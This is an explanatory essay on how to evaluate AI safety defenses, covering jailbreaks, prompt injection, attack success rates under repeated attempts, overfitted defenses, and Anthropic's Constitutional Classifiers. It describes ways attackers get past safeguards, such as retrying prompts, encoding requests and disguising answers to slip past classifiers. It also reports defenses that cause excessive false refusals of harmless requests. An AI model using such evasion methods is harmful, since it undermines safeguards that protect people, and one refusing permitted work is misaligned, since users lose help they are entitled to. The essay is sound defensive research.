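# How to evaluate AI safety measures whose benefits appear only under rare or adversarial inputs

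## Why a useful defense can leave standard test scores unchanged

A defense is any measure meant to prevent harmful behavior by an AI language model, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering what users send. Some defenses act only on very rare inputs, or on inputs that an attacker has crafted to get past the model's other safeguards. These defenses are hard to evaluate because most safety tests contain few such inputs, so a system can score the same with or without the defense.

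### Basic terms

In a standard evaluation, testers send a system ordinary or directly harmful requests, without trying to get around its defenses, and count the harmful responses. For example, AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts per language across twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm.

Attackers use less direct methods, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a role-play. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that users who jailbreak a model go against its designer's intent, while an outsider who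 uses prompt injection goes against the user's intent, for example by getting the model to leak private data or delete files.

A trigger input is any input, natural or crafted, on which a given defense could change the outcome. For a defense against jailbreaks, the trigger inputs are mostly jailbreaks. A natural one might be an innocent but oddly worded question that leads the model to give a harmful answer.

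In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for inputs that make a system fail. Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge (a person or a model) rates as achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. The counting rule matters because an attacker with a hundred tries at each goal will reach more goals than an attacker with one.

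The most basic defense is safety training, in which developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In adversarial training, developers also look for inputs on which the model fails, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and train again, often for several rounds. Classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that read the user's input or the main model's output and block whatever they rate as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which are called false refusals. Developers often combine defenses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, combines trained refusals, classifiers, and a search for abuse after the fact.

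### The argument from unchanged scores

Suppose a developer adds a defense, reruns the standard evaluations and gets the same scores as before. It is tempting to conclude that the defense is useless:

1. Standard evaluations measure how safe a system is.
2. Adding the defense left the scores unchanged.
3. Therefore the defense did not make the system safer.

The trouble is in premise 1. A standard evaluation measures how often a system fails on the inputs in the test, and those may include almost no trigger inputs. Let *q* be the share of trigger inputs in the test, *f₀* the failure rate on them without the defense, and *f₁* the failure rate on them with it. On all other inputs the defense makes no difference, by definition. The overall failure rate therefore falls by

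*q* × (*f₀* − *f₁*).

When *q* is close to zero, so is the product, however good the defense is. Suppose a test has 2,000 prompts, two of which are trigger inputs, and a defense cuts the failure rate on trigger inputs from 80% to 10%. The expected change in the score is 0.07 percentage points, or between one and two prompts. Testers would need a far larger test to distinguish that change from chance. If an attacker sent only trigger inputs, the defense would lower the failure rate by the full 70 percentage points.

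Scores can also stay unchanged for simpler reasons. One is saturation, where models already pass nearly all of a test and have little room to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for introducing harder benchmarks alongside its earlier "Standard" evaluations. Another is that the defense was switched off during the test. OpenAI runs those harder benchmarks without system-level safeguards to check the model's own behavior, so a new classifier could not change the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar choice. The two models share identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, so the results could not reflect those safeguards.

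There is also direct evidence that standard scores are a poor guide to behavior under attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight openly available models, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Violent crime looked like the safest hazard on the plain prompts, with 1.56% unsafe responses, but its share rose to 16.67% on the rewritten ones, the largest increase of any hazard.

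These figures are rough. The 1.56% is three responses out of 192, from 24 violent-crime prompts given to eight models. When Maple and colleagues checked the automated judge against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, and they advise against treating the absolute rates as precise. Three of the eight models also went against the pattern, giving fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These models may be robust to the attack, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts.

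*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), another comparison of models, found that adding jailbreaks substantially changed the safety rankings. Llama models looked robust against direct harmful requests, but on one group of tests, jailbreaks raised the attack success rate against them several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. The rate for Claude models sometimes fell. So two models can look alike on direct requests and behave very differently under attack, and the same could be true of one model before and after a developer adds a defense.

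### The opposite error

Unchanged standard scores provide little evidence about whether a defense works, because they are probably what a developer would see both from a defense that helps greatly on rare or adversarial inputs and from one that does nothing. A developer who gave the defense a 30% chance of working before the test should still give it about 30% afterwards.

The unchanged score is some evidence that the defense has not made the system noticeably worse on the kind of request in the test. That is worth knowing, but it does not show whether the defense works on the rare or adversarial inputs it was designed for.

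The point about missing trigger inputs is easy to abuse. If a defense's supporters answer every unchanged score by saying that the benefit must appear on other inputs, no result could count against the defense. They need to say which inputs they expect it to help on, and then test it on those inputs.

### Three defenses that look alike

At least three situations can leave a standard test score unchanged. The defense may work on trigger inputs in general, including ones its developers never saw. It may have no effect. Or it may be overfitted, blocking the attacks its developers tuned it on and little else. The invented failure rates below show how the three would look on different tests.

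| System | Standard evaluation | Attacks used in tuning | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| Working defense | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Inert defense | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| Overfitted defense | 1% | 2% | 58% |

The standard evaluation cannot distinguish between the inert, overfitted and working defenses. A test on known attacks shows that the inert defense does not work, but it ranks the overfitted defense above the working one. Only the test on new attacks ranks all three correctly.

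Overfitting seems to be common in practice. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses with methods adapted to each one. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but under the adapted attacks the rate rose above 90% for most of them. One of these defenses, MetaSecAlign, trains a model on examples of prompt injection to resist them. Its attack success rate was 2% on a fixed list of attacks and 96% against an automated search for new ones.

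A defense that stops casual new attacks and fails only under a long search would produce the same pair of figures as an overfitted one. This is because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets, to test whether a defense could be broken and not how hard it was to break. They also acknowledge that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers. An overfitted defense may still stop people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet, but its developers would be wrong to expect the same protection against someone who writes a new one.

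### An early case: Redwood's injury filter

In a 2022 experiment, a standard test and an adversarial test led to different conclusions about the same defense. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, describe the experiment in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a system that would avoid even a single catastrophic failure, and they used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. The system received three sentences from a story and had to add one more without introducing a physical injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those it flagged as introducing an injury. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but got past the classifier.

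The team first trained a baseline classifier on labeled excerpts from fan fiction, then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but fooled the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to make more of them. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score. The team could then compare four classifiers, the baseline and one from each round. All four trained on the same number of examples, with adversarial examples replacing ordinary ones, so a later classifier could not do better just because it had more data.

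For the ordinary test, the team collected 100,033 new passages without looking for difficult ones. Human labelers marked 2,447 of them as injurious. The baseline and fully trained classifiers each missed two of these, and the two intermediate classifiers missed three and two, so the test showed no benefit from adversarial training.

Scores stayed the same partly because the baseline had almost no room to improve. The team had set all four classifiers to reject any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above roughly 0.2%, and this strict threshold already removed nearly every failure that turned up in ordinary text. It also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, yet human raters still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues noted that measuring such reliable classifiers by random sampling is very expensive, since the best and worst differed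 by only one miss even in 100,000 examples.

They also measured how long contractors needed to find a failure on purpose, and here the classifiers differed.

| Time to find one failure | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Training roughly doubled an attacker's work in both cases, and the ranges for the two classifiers do not overlap. The defense therefore had a benefit that the ordinary test could not detect.

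It is harder to say whether this defense worked or was overfitted. The fully trained classifier had learned from hand-written and tool-assisted attacks, and contractors then tested it with more attacks of the same two types, so it may partly have learned to recognize their style. But there is some evidence against pure overfitting. The classifiers that had never been trained on tool-assisted attacks also took longer to break with the tool than the baseline did, so some of the protection carried over to a new method. The fully trained classifier also resisted attacks written against the earlier classifiers, while attacks written against it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that training removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

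The gain was small compared with the original aim. A contractor with the tool could still break the final classifier in under half an hour. Many of the contractors' examples were borderline, with an injury the text only implied, but when members of the research team used the tool, they found failures with direct injuries. The classifiers were tiny by current standards, at 304 million parameters, and a larger model would probably have correctly classified many of the passages they got wrong.

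## What quantity counts as the benefit

Adversarial training did not measurably reduce the number of misses Redwood's injury filter made on ordinary text, but contractors attacking the filter took about twice as long to break it. Both results can be right, because they estimate different quantities. The true quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate is called an estimand. A defense that acts only on trigger inputs has at least four candidate estimands.

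| Estimand | Definition |
|---|---|
| Average harm rate | The share of all queries in real use that end in a failure |
| Harm rate given a trigger input | The share of trigger inputs that end in a failure |
| Worst case over inputs | The failure rate on whichever input works best against the system |
| Cost to the attacker | The time, money, skill or number of attempts that one success takes |

A defense can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another, so developers who say a defense works need to say which quantity they mean.

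### The average benefit per query

The earlier formula for the change in a test score also works for real use, if *q* is now the share of trigger inputs among all queries in real use and not among the prompts in a test. Let *h₀* and *h₁* be the failure rates on those inputs without and with the defense. Failures on other queries are the same either way, so the benefit per query, meaning the fall in the average harm rate, is

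*q* × (*h₀* − *h₁*).

As a running example with invented numbers, suppose that one query in 100,000 is a trigger input, and that the defense cuts the failure rate on these from 40% to 4%. The benefit is 0.00001 × 0.36, or 3.6 failures avoided per million queries. This rate is small, but a billion queries would include 10,000 trigger inputs, and the defense would cut failures on them from 4,000 to 400. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands.

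If a single failure would be a disaster, the chance of having any failure matters more than the number. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the probability that at least one of *n* queries produces the bad behavior when the model answers each query once. If *pᵢ* is the probability for query *i*, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*).

In the running example, the defense would lower the risk of at least one failure over a million queries from 98% to 33%. Over a billion queries, a failure would be almost certain with or without the defense. So the defense might be good enough for a small trial but not for a general release.

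OpenAI's figures on mental health conversations allow a rough estimate of the benefit of a real defense against rare natural inputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model cut responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior by 65–80%. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania, according to *ChatGPT*, heise online's news report on the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses following OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on test prompts related to psychosis. If messages with signs of these problems are the trigger inputs, then *q* is 0.0001, *h₀* is 73% and *h₁* is 8%, and the benefit is about 65 better responses per million messages.

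This estimate assumes that the model does as well on real messages as on the test prompts, but real messages may be harder or easier. *q* also depends on whether it is measured per message or per user. The same signs appear among 0.07% of weekly users, seven times the share of messages, so the benefit would look larger per user than per message.

The formula also assumes that the defense makes no difference on other inputs. This sometimes seems roughly true. OpenAI later added safety summaries to help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time, and its testers found no meaningful user preference in everyday chats between responses with and without them. But some defenses make a system worse on ordinary inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses an image classifier whose defense made it more accurate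 under attack but less accurate otherwise. The defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers of the expected type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

When trigger inputs are much rarer than that, even a tiny side effect matters. In the running example, the defense would have no net benefit if it caused 3.6 new failures per million ordinary queries, assuming all failures are equally bad.

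### Why attackers change the calculation

The formula treats *q* as a fixed number, which is reasonable for rare natural inputs. People in distress, for example, do not change what they write because a developer has updated the model. The developer can estimate *q* from last month's queries and expect the estimate to be about right next month, though *q* may drift as the users change.

In *Class Breaks* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier contrasts attackers, who adjust to defenses, with floods, which do not. Attackers study a system until they find a flaw, then exploit it repeatedly until someone fixes it. One skilled person can also turn the attack into software that anyone can run. In Schneier's example, a burglar has to pick a hotel's mechanical locks one at a time, but a flaw in the design of an electronic lock might let a single key card open every door.

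An average over randomly chosen attacks can overstate a defense's benefit when attackers search for attacks that work and share them. Suppose 1,000 text strings each make an undefended model comply with any request, and a defense blocks 999 of them. If 10,000 attackers each picked one string at random, about ten would succeed, and the defense would look 99.9% effective. But an attacker who tried the strings one by one would find the working one after about 500 attempts on average, and could then post it online, where the other 9,999 attackers could copy it and all succeed.

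The defense still blocks 99.9% of strings, but the failure rate on the inputs the model receives has gone back up to nearly 100%. The worst-case failure rate was 100% all along. The defense created extra work, but mostly for the one person who searched for a string that gets past it.

The example is extreme because it assumes that copying takes no effort and that nobody repairs the defense. A developer who sees the posted string can block it, perhaps within hours. In that case the defense delays attackers, and its value depends on how quickly they find and share new strings compared with how quickly the developer blocks them.

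Gilmer and colleagues point out that if attackers must commit to a method before the defender builds a system, their inputs follow a fixed distribution that the defender can sample and train on. If attackers can instead tailor their method to the finished system, there is no fixed distribution to learn from. An estimate of *q* and *h₁* from last month's attacks therefore describes attackers who had not yet adapted to a defense introduced today.

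Retries can also make the failure rate per attack query misleading. If every attacker used to succeed on the first attempt and now needs ten, that rate has fallen from 100% to 10%, but just as many attackers succeed. They also send ten times as many queries, so *q* has risen. If the defense instead leads some attackers to give up, *q* falls, and a test with a fixed list of attacks will miss that part of the benefit.

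Someone who notices a natural failure can use it as an attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker leaves the input unaltered and hopes the system gets it wrong. An attacker could also keep submitting ordinary examples until one fails. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. A system can therefore have an average harm rate close to zero and still have a very bad worst case.

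### How much the worst case matters

An essay in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, gives the classic argument for focusing on the worst case, which is that defenders have to protect against every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one. The software developer Simon Willison applies a similar standard to prompt injection. He rejects the argument that, because no security fix is perfect, one that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterized queries, and Willison thinks no database would be safe if that fix worked only 99% of the time.

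The comparison works best when attackers can retry easily and one success does the damage. It is weaker when harm grows with the number of successes or when attackers have little reason to persist. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter built to resist deliberate misspellings, which was useful because spammers were using misspellings widely at the time, even though it still made mistakes in the worst case. They also note that companies use imperfect malware detectors against unsophisticated attackers, knowing that a motivated one could get through.

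The worst case is also hard to measure, because nobody can try every input. A better search may find a worse input, so the result of any search is only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. Relying on that result can make a system look safer than it is.

The gap between average and worst case can be large even within one family of attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 variants of an attack that encodes harmful requests, using 100 requests on the open model Mistral-7B. The average variant succeeded on about 16% of requests and the best on 81%. For every request, at least one variant succeeded.

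Each figure applies to a different kind of attacker. The 16% would apply to someone who picked a variant at random, the 81% to someone who copied the best variant and used it for every request, and the 100% to someone willing to try all 36 variants on each request. The second attacker has something close to a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Disabling only the best variant would do little even against an attacker who copies a single variant, because the second-best one succeeded on 80% of requests.

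### When two success rates are comparable

Because an attack success rate can estimate so many things, testers need to specify what theirs estimates before comparing it with another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose that they do this with a probabilistic threat model. An ordinary threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. The probabilistic version has three parts:

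- success criteria, which define the responses that count as failures
- a goal distribution, which gives the harmful requests of interest and how likely each is
- conditions, which cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints

Testers must also choose how to combine several attempts at the same goal into one result. Together, these choices define the quantity being estimated, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. In an actual test, a list of prompts stands in for the goal distribution, and a fallible judge stands in for the success criteria.

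The goal distribution determines whether a test is informative about average harm. If the prompts are a fair sample of the harmful requests that users send, the failure rate should carry over to real use. If researchers made up the prompts, the failure rate may mainly reflect how difficult those prompts are. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that comparing hazards can then be like giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

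Comparing two success rates is meaningful only if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial. If researchers compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one, the result would not show which treatment was better, however many patients they enrolled. The rates must also measure their estimands accurately. Using the same procedure for both systems does not guarantee either condition, and it is not always necessary. For instance, to compare a system's safety in English and French, testers need the same definition of failure but different prompts.

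Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear violation in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. One attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The original researchers reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

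But they had counted differently. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the one to judge. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they drew a single response. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. The comparison gave one attack 392 chances and the other a single chance, so it could not show which attack was better.

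When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings. The rate for the best of 49 responses rose as they made the model's word choices more random. The added randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from almost none to a small one, and 49 attempts were often enough for at least one to succeed.

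### What repeated attempts do to a defense

Sending a plain prompt many times may work about as well as some sophisticated jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Many of the prompts were also not clearly harmful, which probably raised the success rates in both studies.

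Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect under more typical settings. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to the same model at the default randomness of Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, all three automated judges counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, the judges counted at least one success on 50%, 80% and 100% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. For a large share of the requests, the model refused most of the time but not always, which a single response per request did not show.

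A defense's benefit can be large on a single attempt but nearly disappear over many. Suppose the 40% and 4% in the running illustration are the chances of success on each attempt, the same for every goal, and that attempts are independent.

| Attempts per goal | Success without the defense | Success with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 10 | 99% | 34% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 87% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

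A developer who tested the old system with ten attempts and the new one with a single attempt could report that the attack success rate fell from 99% to 4%. With ten attempts on both, it would fall from 99% to 34%. Measured by attacker effort, the benefit is a rise in the average number of attempts needed for a success, from 2.5 to 25. That might stop someone typing prompts by hand, but it would hardly slow down a program that sends thousands.

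If the defense instead always failed on 4% of goals and never on the rest, the attacker's success rate would be 4% after one attempt and still 4% after a hundred. A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish this defense from the one in the table, although this one is far better against a persistent attacker.

The same difference can reverse the ranking of attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly changes the text of a prompt had the lower success rate on a single attempt but the higher one by 15 attempts. Developers who tested only single attempts could end up defending against the less dangerous attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for different numbers of attempts, which would reveal both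 kinds of difference.

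## What the defended system should be compared with

A low attack success rate is evidence for a defense only if the rate would have been higher without it. To check this, testers compare the defended system with a matched baseline, a system that differs only in the defense being tested. If the two differ in any other way, that difference may explain the result.

### What to hold equal

| Hold equal | What can go wrong otherwise |
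|---|---|
| Underlying model | A newer model may resist more attacks by itself |
| Harmful requests and attacks | One system may face easier ones |
| Attacker effort and attempts | More tries lead to more successes |
| Judge | A lenient judge misses failures that a strict one would count |
| Computing cost | A bigger classifier may do better just because it is bigger |
| False refusals | A system that refuses more of everything also refuses more attacks |

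Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used five fairness rules to compare 15 defenses against 19 attacks:

1. Every attacker has the same access, and can only send single prompts and read the answers.
2. Attacks of the same type get the same number of queries per goal.
3. Defenses go on to the attack tests only if the defended models still rank well at answering ordinary instructions.
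4. Attacks keep the same number of queries when they face a defense.
5. The final recommendations weigh security, usefulness and computing resources together.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to make a model comply, so a fair baseline for a jailbreak is the plain request sent the same number of times. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna, an older open model, this baseline succeeded on 98% of goals with 80 queries per goal, while a jailbreak method that uses a language model to rewrite each request succeeded on 91%.

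The right baseline also depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to add a first filter should compare the system with and without it, while one choosing whether to replace an old filter should compare the new filter with the old one.

### Refusing more can look like robustness

False refusals need the most care, because a model can resist attacks just by refusing more requests of every kind. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. In the medical trial that Chouldechova and colleagues use as an analogy, the treatment would similarly have to be judged on side effects and cost as well as survival.

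A defense can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that SafeDecoding, a defense that changes how a model chooses its words, cut attack success rates to between 5% and 22%. But it also raised the false-refusal rate of the model Llama 2 from about 18% to about 80% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Another defense, SafeInfer, did better against attacks and raised false refusals only to about 20%. So most of SafeDecoding's extra refusals probably weren't needed for the protection it gave.

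A system can also fail less often because it has become less capable. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone, and took away the screenshots they needed to see what they were doing. Unsafe actions became less common, but the share of actions that matched neither the safe nor the unsafe option rose from 35% to 77%. A test that counted only unsafe actions would have rated the agents as safer without screenshots.

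### Matching the false-refusal rate

A defense may stop more attacks only because it refuses more queries overall. To check for this, testers can measure how often the defended system refuses harmless queries, then adjust a simpler baseline, such as the old filter with a stricter threshold, until it refuses them equally often. They then run the same attacks on both systems. The invented figures below show why matching the false refusal rates matters.

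| System | False refusals | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter, usual threshold | 0.1% | 30% |
| Old filter, stricter threshold | 0.5% | 12% |
| New defense | 0.5% | 10% |

Attack success is 20 percentage points lower with the new defense than with the old filter at its usual threshold. The developer could have achieved 18 of those points by making the old filter stricter, so the new defense itself adds only two.

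If there is no old filter, testers can build a crude one. For example, they can block any message that contains a listed word and lengthen the list until its false-refusal rate matches the defended system's. An elaborate defense that does no better than the word list at the same false-refusal rate is hard to justify.

Testers also have to choose which harmless queries to use. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates as harmful ones. If a model refuses both, it is probably reacting to the template rather than the request. This may be acceptable if few ordinary users write that way, so testers also need a sample of real traffic to see how much the refusals would affect users.

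### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good case study because their false-refusal rate has varied widely between versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design. Developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the system should allow and block, such as allowing explanations of high-school chemistry and blocking advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write harmful and harmless requests and answers, and the developers add variations such as translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks.

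They then train two classifiers on this material, one for prompts and one for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

The first version of the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set the thresholds to favor robustness, and the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. It held up well in thousands of hours of red-teaming, but that alone does not show that the classifiers could distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. A crude filter that blocked every conversation about chemistry, biology or nuclear physics might have held up as well, perhaps with fewer refusals.

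Later results make this explanation less plausible. Sharma and colleagues improved the training data, expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. On the original range of weapons topics, the improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and prompts sampled from the red-teaming succeeded less often against it than against the first version. This suggests that the system could be about as robust without refusing 44% of traffic. However, the comparison may overstate the improved version's robustness, because the red-teamers wrote their prompts to attack the first version.

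Sharma and colleagues also trained a version for chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They compared it with three simpler filters, each made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier. The trained version blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. When one system is better on every measure, testers can rank the two without matching their false-refusal rates.

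### Why "no significant loss" does not show harmlessness

Anthropic described the 0.38-point rise as "not statistically significant" in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, in a blog post on its 2025 system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers may still have harmed ordinary users, because an ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small sample often fail to contradict it even when the difference is real.

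Suppose the unguarded model refused 1% of 5,000 conversations and the guarded one refused 1.38% of another 5,000. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from −0.05 to 0.81 percentage points. The data would be compatible with no increase, but also with eight extra refusals per 1,000 conversations.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Let *r₀* and *r₁* be the refusal rates on harmless queries without and with the defense. Before seeing any results, the testers choose a margin *Δ*, the largest increase they would accept. The test then starts by assuming that the defense is unacceptably worse,

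*r₁* − *r₀* ≥ *Δ*,

and asks whether the data contradict that. In practice, testers can compute a confidence interval for the increase and declare the defense non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below *Δ*. A small sample gives a wide interval, so it makes the test harder to pass.

Running the same conversations through both systems can make the analysis more precise. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. If the classifiers only add refusals, they caused all 19, and natural variation between two samples no longer affects the comparison. The table compares this approach with the illustration above.

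| Design | 95% interval for the increase | Rules out no increase? | Passes with a 0.5-point margin? | Passes with a 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate samples | −0.05 to 0.81 | No | No | Yes |
| Same conversations in both systems | 0.23 to 0.59 | Yes | No | Yes |

If both systems were tested on the same conversations, the increase would be statistically significant but still acceptable to a developer who had set a margin of one percentage point. Anthropic later treated the increase as real. Its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists the 0.38% increase among the first system's tradeoffs and reports work to reduce it.

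Testers have to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always pick one that the system passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activity of tool-using models, tested whether two sets of effects were equivalent to within seven percentage points, and all five comparisons passed. The researchers called this check exploratory because they had added it at a reviewer's suggestion, after seeing the main results, and because nobody had shown independently that a seven-point difference was negligible.

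The margin also needs a scale that people can interpret. Luo and Han considered rejecting any defense that lowered a model's score by more than 10% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with another model's. They decided against it because the score is relative, and it is hard to say how much a 10% loss matters. A refusal rate is easier to judge, since a margin of half a percentage point allows five extra refusals per 1,000 harmless conversations.

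The average loss can be acceptable even when the loss for one group of users is large. Sharma and colleagues found that the chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. On chemistry-related conversations with real users, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model already refused. A developer who wants the model to stay useful to chemists should set a separate margin for them.

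### The 2026 comparison

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the original design with three newer ones. Attackers had found ways to make the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless without the prompt. The first new design, an "exchange classifier", therefore checks the answer together with the prompt. The next design saves computing power by screening all traffic with a lightweight first stage and passing only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from the main model's internal activity.

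| Design | Model it guarded | Computing cost of the classifiers (original = 100) | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

To compare the original design with the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Red-teamers then found about half as many serious jailbreaks per query in the exchange classifier. Because both systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, extra refusals are unlikely to explain the difference.

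The match did not hold exactly in real use, where the original design refused nearly twice as much traffic as the exchange classifier. This mismatch should have favored the original design, so it strengthens the case for the exchange classifier. A mismatch could mislead in other cases. When Cunningham and colleagues matched a probe and two separate classifiers on WildChat, the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

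A bigger weakness is that the original classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, so some of the difference could come from the models. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this probably matters little, because the 2025 study showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. In that study, safety training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding the two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

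This reply is reasonable but leaves some doubt. The 2025 figures compare versions of one model with and without safety training, so they are weak evidence about how two generations of models differ. A more capable model might refuse more attacks, or it might be better at following the complicated instructions that some attacks involve. Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another, so an attacker can get worse answers from a model that copes poorly with the attack. I expect the model matters less than the classifiers here, but running both classifier systems on the same model would settle the question.

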